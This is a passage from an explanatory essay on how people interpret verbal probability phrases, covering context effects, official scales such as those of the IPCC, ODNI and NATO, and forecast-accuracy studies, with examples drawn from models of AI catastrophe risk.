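| Expressing uncertainty | 57% (669) | 55% (324) |
| Being tactful | 71% (141) | 74% (486) |
| Either | 59% (810) | 67% (810) |

The average for deafness was eight points higher than for insomnia overall, but the difference nearly disappears within each of the first two rows. It arises because 60% of people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17% for insomnia. If only 17% had thought so for deafness, its average would have been about 58%. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave them almost identical numbers.

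This is good evidence that tact and high readings go together, but it doesn't show which causes which. The question about tact came last, so someone who had already given deafness a high number might have chosen "tactful" to make sense of it. The researchers also excluded 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness. Those people could have been a useful test, because their readings should go the other way if the explanation is right.

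Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, tested whether speakers change their words out of tact. They asked 132 Americans to warn a friend of a 50% chance that a used car would break down, and of a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value. The participants chose from seven phrases and then gave their reason. About two fifths of the reasons were either tact or caution in case the speaker turned out to be wrong.

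For the car, 51% of the tactful speakers chose a phrase that meant less than an even chance, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to convey the probability. For the shares, however, tactful speakers chose a phrase that was too strong (35%) more often than one that was too weak (26%). A reader who always adds a few points to allow for tact will therefore sometimes make the error worse.

These speakers had to choose a probability phrase, so they could soften the news only through that choice. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty* (2023), people wrote letters about a diagnosis in their own words. They softened bad news by signalling that something unwelcome was coming, but didn't add explicit hedges. A second group's ratings suggested that the softening didn't change the meaning.

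Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension*, reports another problem with the explanation. People considered it tactful to say that "a few" patients suffer a severe side effect, but they did not think it was more likely than a milder one described in the same way. Severity did raise their estimates when the risk was written as "1 in X". Recognising tact is therefore not enough to make people raise their estimates, and replacing a word with a number may not stop severity from raising them.

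Tact probably affects reports about AI less than conversations with a doctor, because the author isn't telling a particular reader about that reader's own future. Caution could matter more, because authors have reputations to protect. It can make the wording stronger or weaker, depending on whether an author would rather be accused of raising a false alarm or of missing a real danger.

### What the reader already believes

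The evidence for an effect of base rates is stronger. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox gave professional weather forecasters statements about medical events. On average, the forecasters read "chance" as 39% when it described something common, a soccer player's twisted ankle turning out to be a sprain and not a fracture. They read it as only 18% when it described a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot.

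The flu-shot outcome was much worse than the other, so if severity raised the numbers, it must have raised them by less than rarity lowered them. The forecasters used "chance" at work for 30% to 50% probabilities of rain, but that training evidently didn't fix the word's meaning in other contexts.

In a second experiment, students read forecasts that were similar in content but differed in the event's base rate, or how likely it was beforehand. For example, snow in the mountains of North Carolina is more common in December than in October, and people give a higher number to "probable" for December. Base rates strongly affected the numbers given to neutral words, such as "possible", and to words for high probabilities, but had much less effect on those for low probabilities.

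The students' readings looked like an average of the word's meaning and the base rate. A simple version is:

reading = w × (usual value of the word) + (1 − w) × (reader's own probability)

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose w is 0.7 and "likely" usually means 75%. A reader who puts the probability of failing to correct a misaligned AI system at 90% will read "failure is likely" as about 80%. A reader who puts it at 10% will read the same sentence as about 56%. The readings differ only because the two readers disagree about AI, though the difference could be mistaken for a disagreement about what "likely" means.

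Readers can sensibly use background knowledge to interpret a vague sentence. But if the modeller treats the resulting number as the author's independent opinion and averages it with the reader's own, the reader's opinion counts twice. The same can happen if a language model interprets the sentence.

Tsao and Wallsten found that the meanings of phrases for low and middling probabilities depended on whether there were two possible outcomes or four. A reader might therefore interpret "possible" differently for a yes/no node than for a node with four levels of severity.

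Using numbers reduces these problems but does not eliminate them. Windschitl and Weber (1999), in *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%*, told people that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching a mild form of malaria. People who thought the traveller was going to Calcutta described this chance in stronger words, and later remembered a higher number, than people who thought the destination was Honolulu. Some of these effects came from how typical the event seemed of its setting, regardless of its base rate. A modeller should therefore record an expert's number immediately rather than reconstruct it from memory or from the expert's later comments.

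### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

The psychologists Teigen and Brun found that two phrases can stand for similar numbers and still have different effects. For example, "a small possibility" directs attention to the event happening, while "quite uncertain" directs attention to its not happening. This property is called directionality.

You would probably finish "There is a small possibility that the safeguard will work, because…" with a reason why it might work, but "It is quite uncertain that the safeguard will work, because…" with a reason why it might not. In one of Teigen and Brun's experiments, people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than when this was "quite uncertain", although they gave the two phrases similar probabilities.

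Directionality shouldn't matter if the reader immediately writes down a number, but it can matter if somebody summarises the text first. The summary may list the safeguard as a defence if it is based on the first sentence, but as a weakness if it is based on the second. A modeller working from those summaries would probably enter different numbers. Sirota and Juanchich left words such as "unlikely" and "uncertain" off their list so that people wouldn't choose a phrase for its direction instead of its strength.

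Converting between an event and its opposite can also cause mistakes. "It is quite uncertain that people will correct the system" implies a low or middling probability of success, but because it draws attention to failure, a hurried reader may enter that number as the probability of failure. "Possible but unlikely" draws attention both to the event happening and to it not happening, and the order matters because "unlikely but possible" ends by drawing attention to the danger.

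### Speakers and listeners

Wallsten and Budescu describe two experiments, with very different methods, in which listeners generally gave probability phrases values closer to 50% than speakers had intended. In one of them, people also treated phrases that someone else had chosen as vaguer than phrases they had chosen themselves.

Moving every reading towards 50% changes the overall probability of a chain of steps, even though some values rise and others fall. Suppose an author means 0.05, 0.70 and 0.90 for three steps, which multiply to 0.032. If a reader moves each value a tenth of the way towards 0.5, they become 0.095, 0.68 and 0.86, which multiply to 0.056. The reader's estimate of the risk is almost 1.8 times the author's, because the smallest probability nearly doubles while the other two fall only slightly.

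Patt and Schrag tested how people describe and interpret the chances of mild and severe events. They divided 152 science students at Boston University into four equal groups. Students in two groups played a television weather forecaster describing a 10% chance of an event, which was a devastating hurricane for one group and early snow flurries for the other. The other two groups heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a range of probabilities for it.

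The speakers used stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow. The listeners assigned lower probabilities to the hurricane, most often choosing 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag conclude that speakers exaggerate when the stakes are high and that listeners expect this and correct for it.

This contradicts the usual severity effect among listeners, but the students may also have thought that a hurricane near Boston had a lower base rate than September snow. That could explain their lower numbers even if they didn't expect speakers to exaggerate. It wouldn't explain the speakers' choices, because both groups of speakers were describing the same 10% chance.

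*The Effect of Catastrophe Potential on the Interpretation of Numerical Probabilities* (1997) supports the finding about speakers. People rated the same numerical probabilities as larger when they concerned potentially catastrophic hazards, and a second study found similar results after controlling for factors such as base rates. Someone who considers 5% a large probability for a catastrophe will probably choose a stronger word for it, which a table based on everyday events would then convert to a number above 5%.

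Harris, Jenkins and colleagues (2022) asked ear, nose and throat surgeons which phrases they used to describe the risks of surgery, then compared how surgeons and laypeople interpreted the ten most common ones. Interpretations varied considerably among the surgeons as well as among the laypeople.

### Other languages and second languages

Context effects also occur in French and Norwegian. Wallsten and Budescu report that people gave 24 French expressions higher values on average when the expressions described a child's chance of passing a test than when they described the chance of failing it. Teigen found that people used and understood Norwegian phrases differently depending on the number of alternatives and how likely each one was.

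It is harder to tell whether a word and its dictionary translation stand for the same number. The French participants who thought the doctor was expressing uncertainty put "possible" insomnia at 57%, while the mostly English-speaking participants in Kucharski's quiz put "could happen" at about 40%. Language may not explain the difference, because the French participants were interpreting a doctor's statement about their own health, on a scale that began at 10%, and the quiz didn't mention an event.

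A proper comparison needs at least three groups reading about the same events: native English speakers reading English, non-native speakers reading English, and people with the same native language as the second group reading a translation. Comparing the first two groups would show whether non-native readers understand English phrases differently, and comparing the last two would show whether translation changes the number. Without such a test, a modeller shouldn't apply an English table to a translated report, or assume that an author writing in a second language uses "likely" as a native speaker would.

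### "Unlikely" for rain and for human extinction

One text might call rain tomorrow "unlikely", and another might call human extinction this century "unlikely". A reader has to enter a number for each in a network. Surveys that present the word without context suggest about 20% for both.

Suppose the reader's own probabilities are 30% for rain and 0.1% for extinction. "Unlikely" gets a fairly high weight of 0.8 because it is a low-probability word. The averaging formula then gives 22% for rain and 16% for extinction.

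The 16% depends heavily on averaging percentages. The formula can't give less than 0.8 × 20% = 16%, even if the reader considers extinction impossible. If the reader instead takes a geometric mean of the odds with the same weights, rain stays at 22% but extinction falls to about 8%. The experiments on base rates used much more common events, so they don't show which figure is closer.

For severity, we can borrow the size of the effect from the French experiment, where the average rose from 59% to 67%. Adding eight points to 20% gives 28%, and raising it by the same proportion gives 23%. The other effects make less exact predictions:

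| Effect, taken alone | Rain | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of context | 20% | 20% |
| Reader's own belief | 22% | 8–16% |
| Severity, through cost or tact | about 20% | 23–28% |
| Reader expects exaggeration | about 20% | perhaps under 10% |
| Direction of "unlikely" | 20%, but attention goes to a dry day | 20%, but the reader may dismiss the risk |
| Readings closer to 50% than intended | writer meant less than 20% | writer meant less than 20% |

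The possible readings for extinction range from about 8% to 28%, a factor of 3.5, before counting any disagreement about the word itself. The reader's own belief will probably matter most, because the numbers for the ankle and the flu shot differed by 21 points, compared with eight for deafness and insomnia. If so, the reader will enter a lower number for extinction than for rain, even though extinction is more severe.

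That number could still be far too high if the writer uses "unlikely" for very small probabilities. The modeller can at least check how much readers' own beliefs affect the result by asking several people with different views to write down their own probability of extinction first, then the probability they think the writer meant. If readers with higher probabilities of their own also attribute higher ones to the writer, the average partly reflects the readers' opinions, and the modeller shouldn't use it as the writer's probability.

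## Experiments with official scales that define the words

Defining a word is one way to stop its meaning from changing with the context. Several organisations publish a **fixed scale**, an official table that assigns a numerical range to each verbal phrase. Their writers choose phrases from the table, and readers can look them up. A modeller can use the table to convert the phrases in these organisations' reports into numerical ranges, which is useful if the writers and readers follow it.

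### Four official scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. American intelligence analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also known as ICD 203. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reproduce NATO's 2016 intelligence scale in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. The British column, taken from Ho and colleagues, shows an older Defence Intelligence scale, a forerunner of today's "probability yardstick".

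| Phrase* | IPCC | US (ICD 203) | NATO | British (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% | no term | over 90% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | over 90% | 75–85% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 60–90% | 55–70% |
| Even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% | 40–60% | no term |
| Realistic possibility | no term | no term | no term | 25–50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 10–40% | 15–20% |
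| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% | no term | no term |

*The exact wording varies. For example, the IPCC's lowest phrase is "exceptionally unlikely", and NATO writes "highly" instead of "very".

"Likely" means 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO. A 58% probability is "likely" in an American report but close to an even chance in a NATO or IPCC one. The British range for "unlikely" ends at 20%, where the American range begins.

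### Nested ranges, separate ranges and gaps

The IPCC's ranges are nested, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The other three scales give each phrase a separate range.

A nested range only sets a limit on the probability. Under the IPCC's rules, "unlikely" correctly describes both a 30% chance and a chance of one in a million. The rules don't guarantee that a chance below 10% will be called "very unlikely", so a reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 10–33% may be wrong.

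The IPCC's earlier ranges did not overlap. Its *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment* gives 66–90% for "likely" and 90–99% for "very likely", which match the table that Smit and colleagues used for the criminal appeal. It also defines "high confidence" as about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct. In the newer guidance, confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret it as a probability. A modeller could therefore enter 0.8 for "high confidence" in the older report but not in later ones.

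The British scale has five gaps between its ranges, each five points wide, so a quarter of all percentages have no phrase. An analyst who thinks an event is 12% likely has to round it to "highly unlikely" or "unlikely", and the reader can't tell that the estimate was rounded. The American ranges have no gaps between 1% and 99%, but neighbouring phrases share their endpoints, so an event with a probability of exactly 20% is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

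These differences matter when a model multiplies probabilities. Suppose a report calls deployment of a misaligned AI system "unlikely", failed correction "likely" and the resulting catastrophe "very likely". The four scales give these results for the chain:

| Scale | Lowest product | Product of midpoints | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 0 | 0.130 | 0.330 |
| US | 0.088 | 0.192 | 0.342 |
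| NATO | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.360 |
| British | 0.062 | 0.088 | 0.119 |

At the midpoints of their ranges, the American scale gives more than twice the risk that the British scale does. The IPCC scale gives a lower limit of zero, because its range for "unlikely" includes zero.

### Almost no words below 1%

None of the scales distinguishes between very small probabilities. NATO's "highly unlikely" covers everything below 10%, so a 9% risk and a 0.1% risk get the same phrase. The IPCC's phrase for 0–1% covers both one in 200 and one in a billion. The American scale starts at 1%, so an analyst who follows it strictly has no phrase for anything rarer.

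Many catastrophe estimates are below 1%, where the lowest phrase on the official American scale begins. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% on average. If an American analyst described this as "almost no chance", which the scale defines as 1–5%, and a modeller entered the midpoint, the risk would become 3%, twelve times as high. Kent's chart had the same limitation, since its lowest phrase went down only to about 2%.

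Adding more phrases might help, but readers would have to tell them apart. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) suggest reserving some phrases for narrow ranges at the ends of the scale, such as 0–1%, but warn that people may struggle to remember more than seven phrases. Writing a number, such as 0.25%, avoids this problem.

The official guidance does address some other difficulties of catastrophe models. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to judge a cause separately from an effect that depends on it, so they can write that an outcome would be very likely if an improbable event happened. Authors may use "about as likely as not" only for an actual estimate, not to express ignorance as the maximum-entropy rule does with 0.5. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them as a group. Doing this could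 have shown Kent's board that its members disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant.

### Whether readers follow the IPCC scale

Budescu, Broomell and Por tested the IPCC's scale in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors had meant. One group saw only the words. Another could look at the official table whenever they liked, and a third saw the numbers next to the phrase in each sentence.

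According to Mandel and Irwin, the group that read sentences with numbers in them gave estimates that agreed best with the scale. This group also gave narrower ranges, and its estimates were less bunched around 50%.

Budescu and colleagues later repeated the test with larger samples. The measure here is the percentage of best estimates that fell inside the official range, and the figures come from Wintle and colleagues:

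| Study | Words only | Table available | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National survey, 2012 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| International study, 2014 | not tested | 27% | 40% |

The international study was part of a survey of more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. People who had a link to the table opened it only about one time in eight, which helps explain why the table was of so little use.

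These scores are very low. The official ranges for the four phrases in the test cover about 22% of the scale on average, so picking numbers at random would have scored about 22%. People weren't answering at random, but the numbers they ordinarily attach to the words often fall outside the IPCC's ranges. In Kucharski's quiz, for instance, the average for "highly likely" was 85%, while the IPCC's "very likely" starts at 90%. The people in the 2012 survey also barely distinguished "unlikely", which they put at 44% on average, from "likely", at 54%.

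Small changes in how a scale presents its ranges may help. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave more extreme estimates after reading "66–100%" than after reading "> 66%". The two ranges mean the same, but readers may take "> 66%" to mean a number just above 66%.

### Whether readers follow the American scale

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ICD 203. They recruited 924 people, about half of them in Australia, and gave them eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. People saw the phrases alone, with a link to the full table, with a numerical range that appeared when they moved the mouse over the phrase, or with the range in brackets after the phrase.

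The researchers' main measure compared each reader's whole range with the official one:

overlap = (width of the part that both ranges share) / (distance from the lowest to the highest end of the two ranges)

Suppose a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points, from 5 to 15. Together they span 19 points, from 1 to 20, so the overlap score is 10/19, or 53%. If the ranges don't meet, the score is negative.

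This measure gives readers a lower score for being more precise than the scale. Someone who interprets "likely" as 60–75% gets 60%, even though their whole range lies within the official 55–80%. Mandel and Irwin, in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore reanalysed the same data by measuring what percentage of the reader's range lies inside the official one. The reader who said 60–75% now gets 100%, and the one who said 1–15% for "very unlikely" gets 10/14, or 71%.

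| What readers saw | Overlap (Wintle and colleagues) | Reader's range inside the official one (Mandel and Irwin) | Best estimate in range (Wintle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Brackets did much better than anything else on all three measures. Mandel and Irwin argue that their measure is fairer because an analyst who writes "likely" means a probability somewhere between 55% and 80%, and doesn't necessarily think every value in that range is possible. But a reader who narrows "likely" to 60–61% also gets full marks on their measure, although the word doesn't justify such a narrow range. A modeller who did this would understate the uncertainty.

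Only 47% of the people given a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Their overlap was still only 44%. When the range appeared in brackets, people's best estimates still fell outside it 18% of the time.

"Unlikely" had the worst agreement of the four phrases. The best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" also varied more than those for "likely" and "very likely", with standard deviations of about 21 points compared with 13. This is a problem for catastrophe models, where errors in small probabilities matter most.

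The American scale seems much easier to follow than the IPCC's, since 59% of best estimates fell within its ranges even when people saw only the words. Its ranges are probably closer to how people ordinarily use the words. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Wintle and colleagues recruited people who had already signed up to hear about a research project, and their sentences were about world politics rather than climate change. Budescu and colleagues found that people's readings of the IPCC's phrases depended partly on their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no relationship between political orientation and best estimates.

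### Fitting the scale to the readers

If readers don't adopt the official definitions, an organisation could change its scale to match how they already understand the phrases. Ho and colleagues tried this for the IPCC, using their survey in which Americans saw the phrases without context. They calculated the cutoffs between neighbouring phrases in two ways.

The peak value method uses only people's best estimates. The researchers rounded these to the nearest five percentage points. For each phrase, they counted how many people chose each number and plotted the counts as a curve. The cutoff between "unlikely" and "likely", for example, is where their curves cross. People chose numbers below that point more often for "unlikely" and numbers above it more often for "likely". The other method puts the cutoffs where the phrases' average membership functions cross.

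| Phrase | IPCC | Peak value | Membership function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 65–100% | 75–100% |

Ho and colleagues checked the new ranges against the answers of British and Australian people who had read the phrases in IPCC sentences. About 40% of best estimates fell inside the peak value ranges and 43% inside the membership function ranges. The IPCC's own ranges contained 27% of best estimates in Britain and 25% in Australia. The Australian figure may be a misprint, because it lies outside its own confidence interval of about 29–38%, but the new ranges do better either way.

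This was a reasonable test because one group of people supplied the cutoffs and another group tested them. The new ranges are slightly wider on average, but that would raise a random guesser's score only from about 22% to 25%. Still, more than half of the answers fell outside even the best new ranges. Moving the cutoffs can correct a misreading that most people share, but it can't make people agree on what the words mean.

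The gain was less clear for intelligence analysts. Ho and colleagues calculated ranges from the ratings of 34 Canadian analysts and tested them on 27 British analysts. With the full list of phrases, agreement was 79% for the membership function ranges, 58% for the peak value ranges, 56% for the British scale and 53% for the American one. With a shorter list that left out "remote chance" and "almost certain", the American scale had 81% agreement, slightly more than either new set of ranges (78% and 79%).

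The American scale did badly on the full list largely because of how the analysts had to answer. They rated only multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and none of these lies in the American ranges for "remote" (1–5%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). An analyst's answer could fall in one of those ranges only if the analyst rated two neighbouring percentages equally highly, because the researchers then averaged them. The low agreement for "remote" (0%) and "almost certain" (12%) is therefore weak evidence of what the analysts understood by the phrases.

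Only 24% of the British analysts put "probably" inside the British scale's official range of 55–70%, and on average they took it to mean 79%. If analysts write with their own meanings in mind, a modeller who looks up "probable" in the official table will enter too low a number. The experiment tested how analysts interpret phrases, so it doesn't show how closely they follow the table when they write a report.

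A scale can also achieve high agreement while conveying little information. If it defined "possible" as 0–100%, agreement would be perfect, but the word would convey nothing about the probability. The new ranges have a milder version of this problem because they widen "very unlikely" from 0–10% to 0–15%. The wider range reflects ordinary usage but is even less helpful for small probabilities.

### Words, numbers or both

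Readers do best when the numbers are in the sentence, so the words may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin showed 1,202 Canadians and Americans a table of the NATO scale, then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. In the forecast, an analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive (or die, in another version). Some people saw only the word, some saw only its numerical range, and some saw both.

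The results for people who had seen the complete NATO table were:

| Format | Reader's range inside the official one | Best estimate in range | Average distance from the official midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 40% | 21 points |
| Word and range | 72% | 69% | 14 points |
| Range only | 75% | 69% | 15 points |

The word added nothing measurable once the range was there. Whether the forecast was about surviving or dying made no significant difference.

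When people saw only the word, their median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. About 37% of this group gave a best estimate between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both the word and the range and 6% of those who saw only the range. Some people may use 50% to mean "I don't know". About 11% of the word-only group answered 50% and gave nearly the same number for their lowest and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people can't easily connect a verbal probability to a number.

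Another possible reason is that the forecast said "half" of the civilians would survive, and people who saw no other number may have taken the 50% from there. The advantage of numbers remained when the researchers left out these answers, although it was smaller.

Rereading the table helped people who saw only the word, but they still agreed with the scale less than people who saw numbers. Removing the numbers from the table itself lowered the share of readers' ranges that fell inside the official range only from 40% to 33%, and had no significant effect on their best estimates. If people remember little of a table they have just seen, looking up the phrase once at the start of a long report probably won't help much.

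About three in ten people who read "60–90%" or "10–40%" gave a best estimate outside that range. Many were probably inattentive, since 19% of all participants gave a best estimate outside the range between their own lowest and highest estimates. Numbers improve communication, but perfect agreement from an online panel is unlikely in any format.

Adding a word to a number can even make people's estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin describe a medical study in which patients read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some read a word with the number, such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10", and others read only the number. Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it much more.

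### The case for words

Most writers still prefer words to numbers. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service in which 99.9% of the probability forecasts were in words, even though meteorologists have plenty of numbers. Words are quicker to produce and feel natural. They also show that an estimate is vague, whereas "63%" may wrongly suggest that someone calculated it.

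The usual reply is that a numerical range can also express vagueness. An author with only a rough idea can write "40–80%", and one with better evidence can write "60–65%". Both might otherwise have written "likely", leaving the reader unable to tell which was more certain. Mastrandrea and colleagues accept this point in the IPCC's guidance, where they prefer a range or a full distribution without the official phrases when authors have enough information. ODNI, by contrast, requires analysts to choose from its list of phrases.

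Another argument for words is that many readers aren't good with numbers, but words defined by a fixed scale still require readers to understand percentages, and also to find and remember the right ones. In both Wintle and colleagues' experiment and Mandel and Irwin's, people with lower numeracy agreed less with the scale. Without a scale, readers wouldn't need the percentages, but each reader would decide what the words mean.

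Vague words can also protect the writer, as Kent suspected, but they make forecasts harder for readers to check.

Intelligence agencies have tried using numbers to express probability. According to *ICs Struggle to Express*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. A Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its director, Alan Barnes, reported that analysts resisted at first because percentages might look like scientific measurements, but that they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their estimates. Barnes was describing his own reform, so his account shows that the change is workable but is weaker evidence that it improved the reports.

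Putting the official range in brackets introduces an ambiguity. Suppose an analyst writes that an attack is "likely [55–80%]". The brackets only define the word, but a reader may take them as the analyst's own range for the attack. Mandel and Irwin point out that the analyst might believe 75–85%, which falls partly under "likely" and partly under "very likely". A modeller who entered 55–80% as the analyst's uncertainty would then include values from 55% to 75%, which the analyst had ruled out, and omit values from 80% to 85%, which the analyst considered possible.

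If the analyst writes "75–85%" without a phrase, this confusion doesn't arise. The same format works for rare events, where an expert can write "0.1–0.5%" instead of choosing a phrase that also covers 9%.

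## Records of forecasts and risk ratings given in words

Asking an expert for a range such as "0.1–0.5%" is worthwhile only if experts can tell such small probabilities apart. Many people who write about foreign policy doubt that anyone can, and regard the extra precision as noise. Researchers need a large number of real forecasts with known outcomes to settle this, because reading experiments test how people interpret a word, not whether the forecast was accurate.

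In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, the volunteers gave percentages for 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers made the percentages as vague as words and measured how much worse the forecasts became.

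### Scoring a vague forecast

Their measure was the **Brier score**, the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers simulated forecasts given in words by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into ranges and replacing each numerical forecast with the midpoint of its range. They used four divisions: the seven ranges of the official American scale, seven equal ranges, three ranges (for low, moderate and high confidence), and two ranges, to simulate reports that only say "we judge that" something will happen.

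In the study's own example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by the end of 2018. We can work out what rounding does to this forecast:

| Version of the forecast | Number | Score if he loses power | Score if he stays | Average score if 60% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| "Likely" on the American scale | 67.5% | 0.106 | 0.456 | 0.246 |
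| Middle of three ranges | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Upper of two ranges | 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.263 |

Assad was still in power at the end of 2018, so rounding to 50% would have improved this particular score. Rounding makes the score worse only on average, and only if the original number contained real information. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average score is:

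average score = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

Even a perfect forecaster scores p × (1 − p). The rest, (f − p)², is the cost of entering f instead of p.

### Which forecasters lost most

The table shows the average percentage increase in the Brier score after rounding:

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | American scale | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
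| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Vague language therefore reduced the accuracy of the best forecasts the most. The figures for the superforecasters (here the top 2% of each year's participants) exaggerate the effect, because their scores were often close to zero. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, an increase of more than 15,000%, and a few such questions can dominate an average. The median increase for superforecasters was 142% with two ranges and only 1.7% with the American scale.

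For everyone else, the loss of accuracy from the American scale was reliable but less than 1%. Friedman and colleagues correctly conclude that official phrases systematically reduce accuracy, but an agency with ordinary forecasters would barely notice the difference.

This loss also assumes an ideal reader who knows the official table and always enters the midpoint. The study did not ask anyone to write or read a phrase. Friedman and colleagues begin with a case where misreading mattered far more than rounding. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were favourable, or above 50%. Rounding 30% to the midpoint of today's official range for "unlikely" would have changed it only to 32.5%.

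Forecasters made finer distinctions if they had an hour of training in probability, worked in a group or answered more questions, although answering more questions also makes small losses easier to detect statistically. Education and numeracy made no measurable difference once the researchers had taken forecasting skill into account, which weakens the case for letting Kent's "poets" avoid numbers.

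### Small probabilities

Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy was lost in different parts of the scale when forecasts were rounded to the seven equal ranges. For superforecasters, rounding worsened the average score by 1.8% when the forecast was near 50%, but by 85.8% when it was between 0 and 14%. Rounding to the American scale lost less accuracy overall, probably because that scale has a separate phrase for 1–5%. A scale for rare events should therefore have narrow ranges at the bottom.

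For forecasters as a whole, by contrast, rounding the lowest forecasts up to about 7% worsened the average score by 3.4% but slightly improved the score on the median question. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Many people who said 1% or 2% were evidently overconfident. A precise small number deserves more trust when the forecaster has an excellent record.

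The Brier score also understates how much errors in small probabilities matter in a catastrophe model. Entering 7% for a true probability of 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by the same amount as entering 50% for 43.1%, since both are wrong by 6.9 percentage points. When the model multiplies a chain of probabilities, the first error makes the result 70 times too high, while the second makes it 16% too high.

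Even with this large dataset, we can't tell whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%. Friedman and colleagues consider nothing finer than whole percentages, and for the logarithmic score they replaced every forecast of 0 with 1%. The volunteers also made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and judging that something has a 1% chance of happening in the next two months is very different from judging that extinction has a 1% chance of happening this century.

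### Scoring intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts make forecasts in words as part of their job, but Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate those forecasts are. A Canadian unit was an exception. Its director, Alan Barnes, made analysts attach numbers to their words. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared the unit's forecasts from 2005 to 2011 with what happened.

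The analysts chose the numbers themselves from nine values (0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of 10), and their manager reviewed their choices. The numbers, such as 1/10 for "very unlikely", appeared only in the internal drafts, so readers of the finished report saw just the words.

The researchers left many judgments unscored. The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts, but the analysts hadn't put numbers on 16% of them because the wording, such as "could" or "might", was too vague. About a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome, and a few other exclusions left 1,514 forecasts. The researchers also excluded all conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which made up 15% of the judgments in the reports. Most of the probabilities in a catastrophe model are conditional, so the scores don't measure accuracy on the kind of forecast a modeller needs most.

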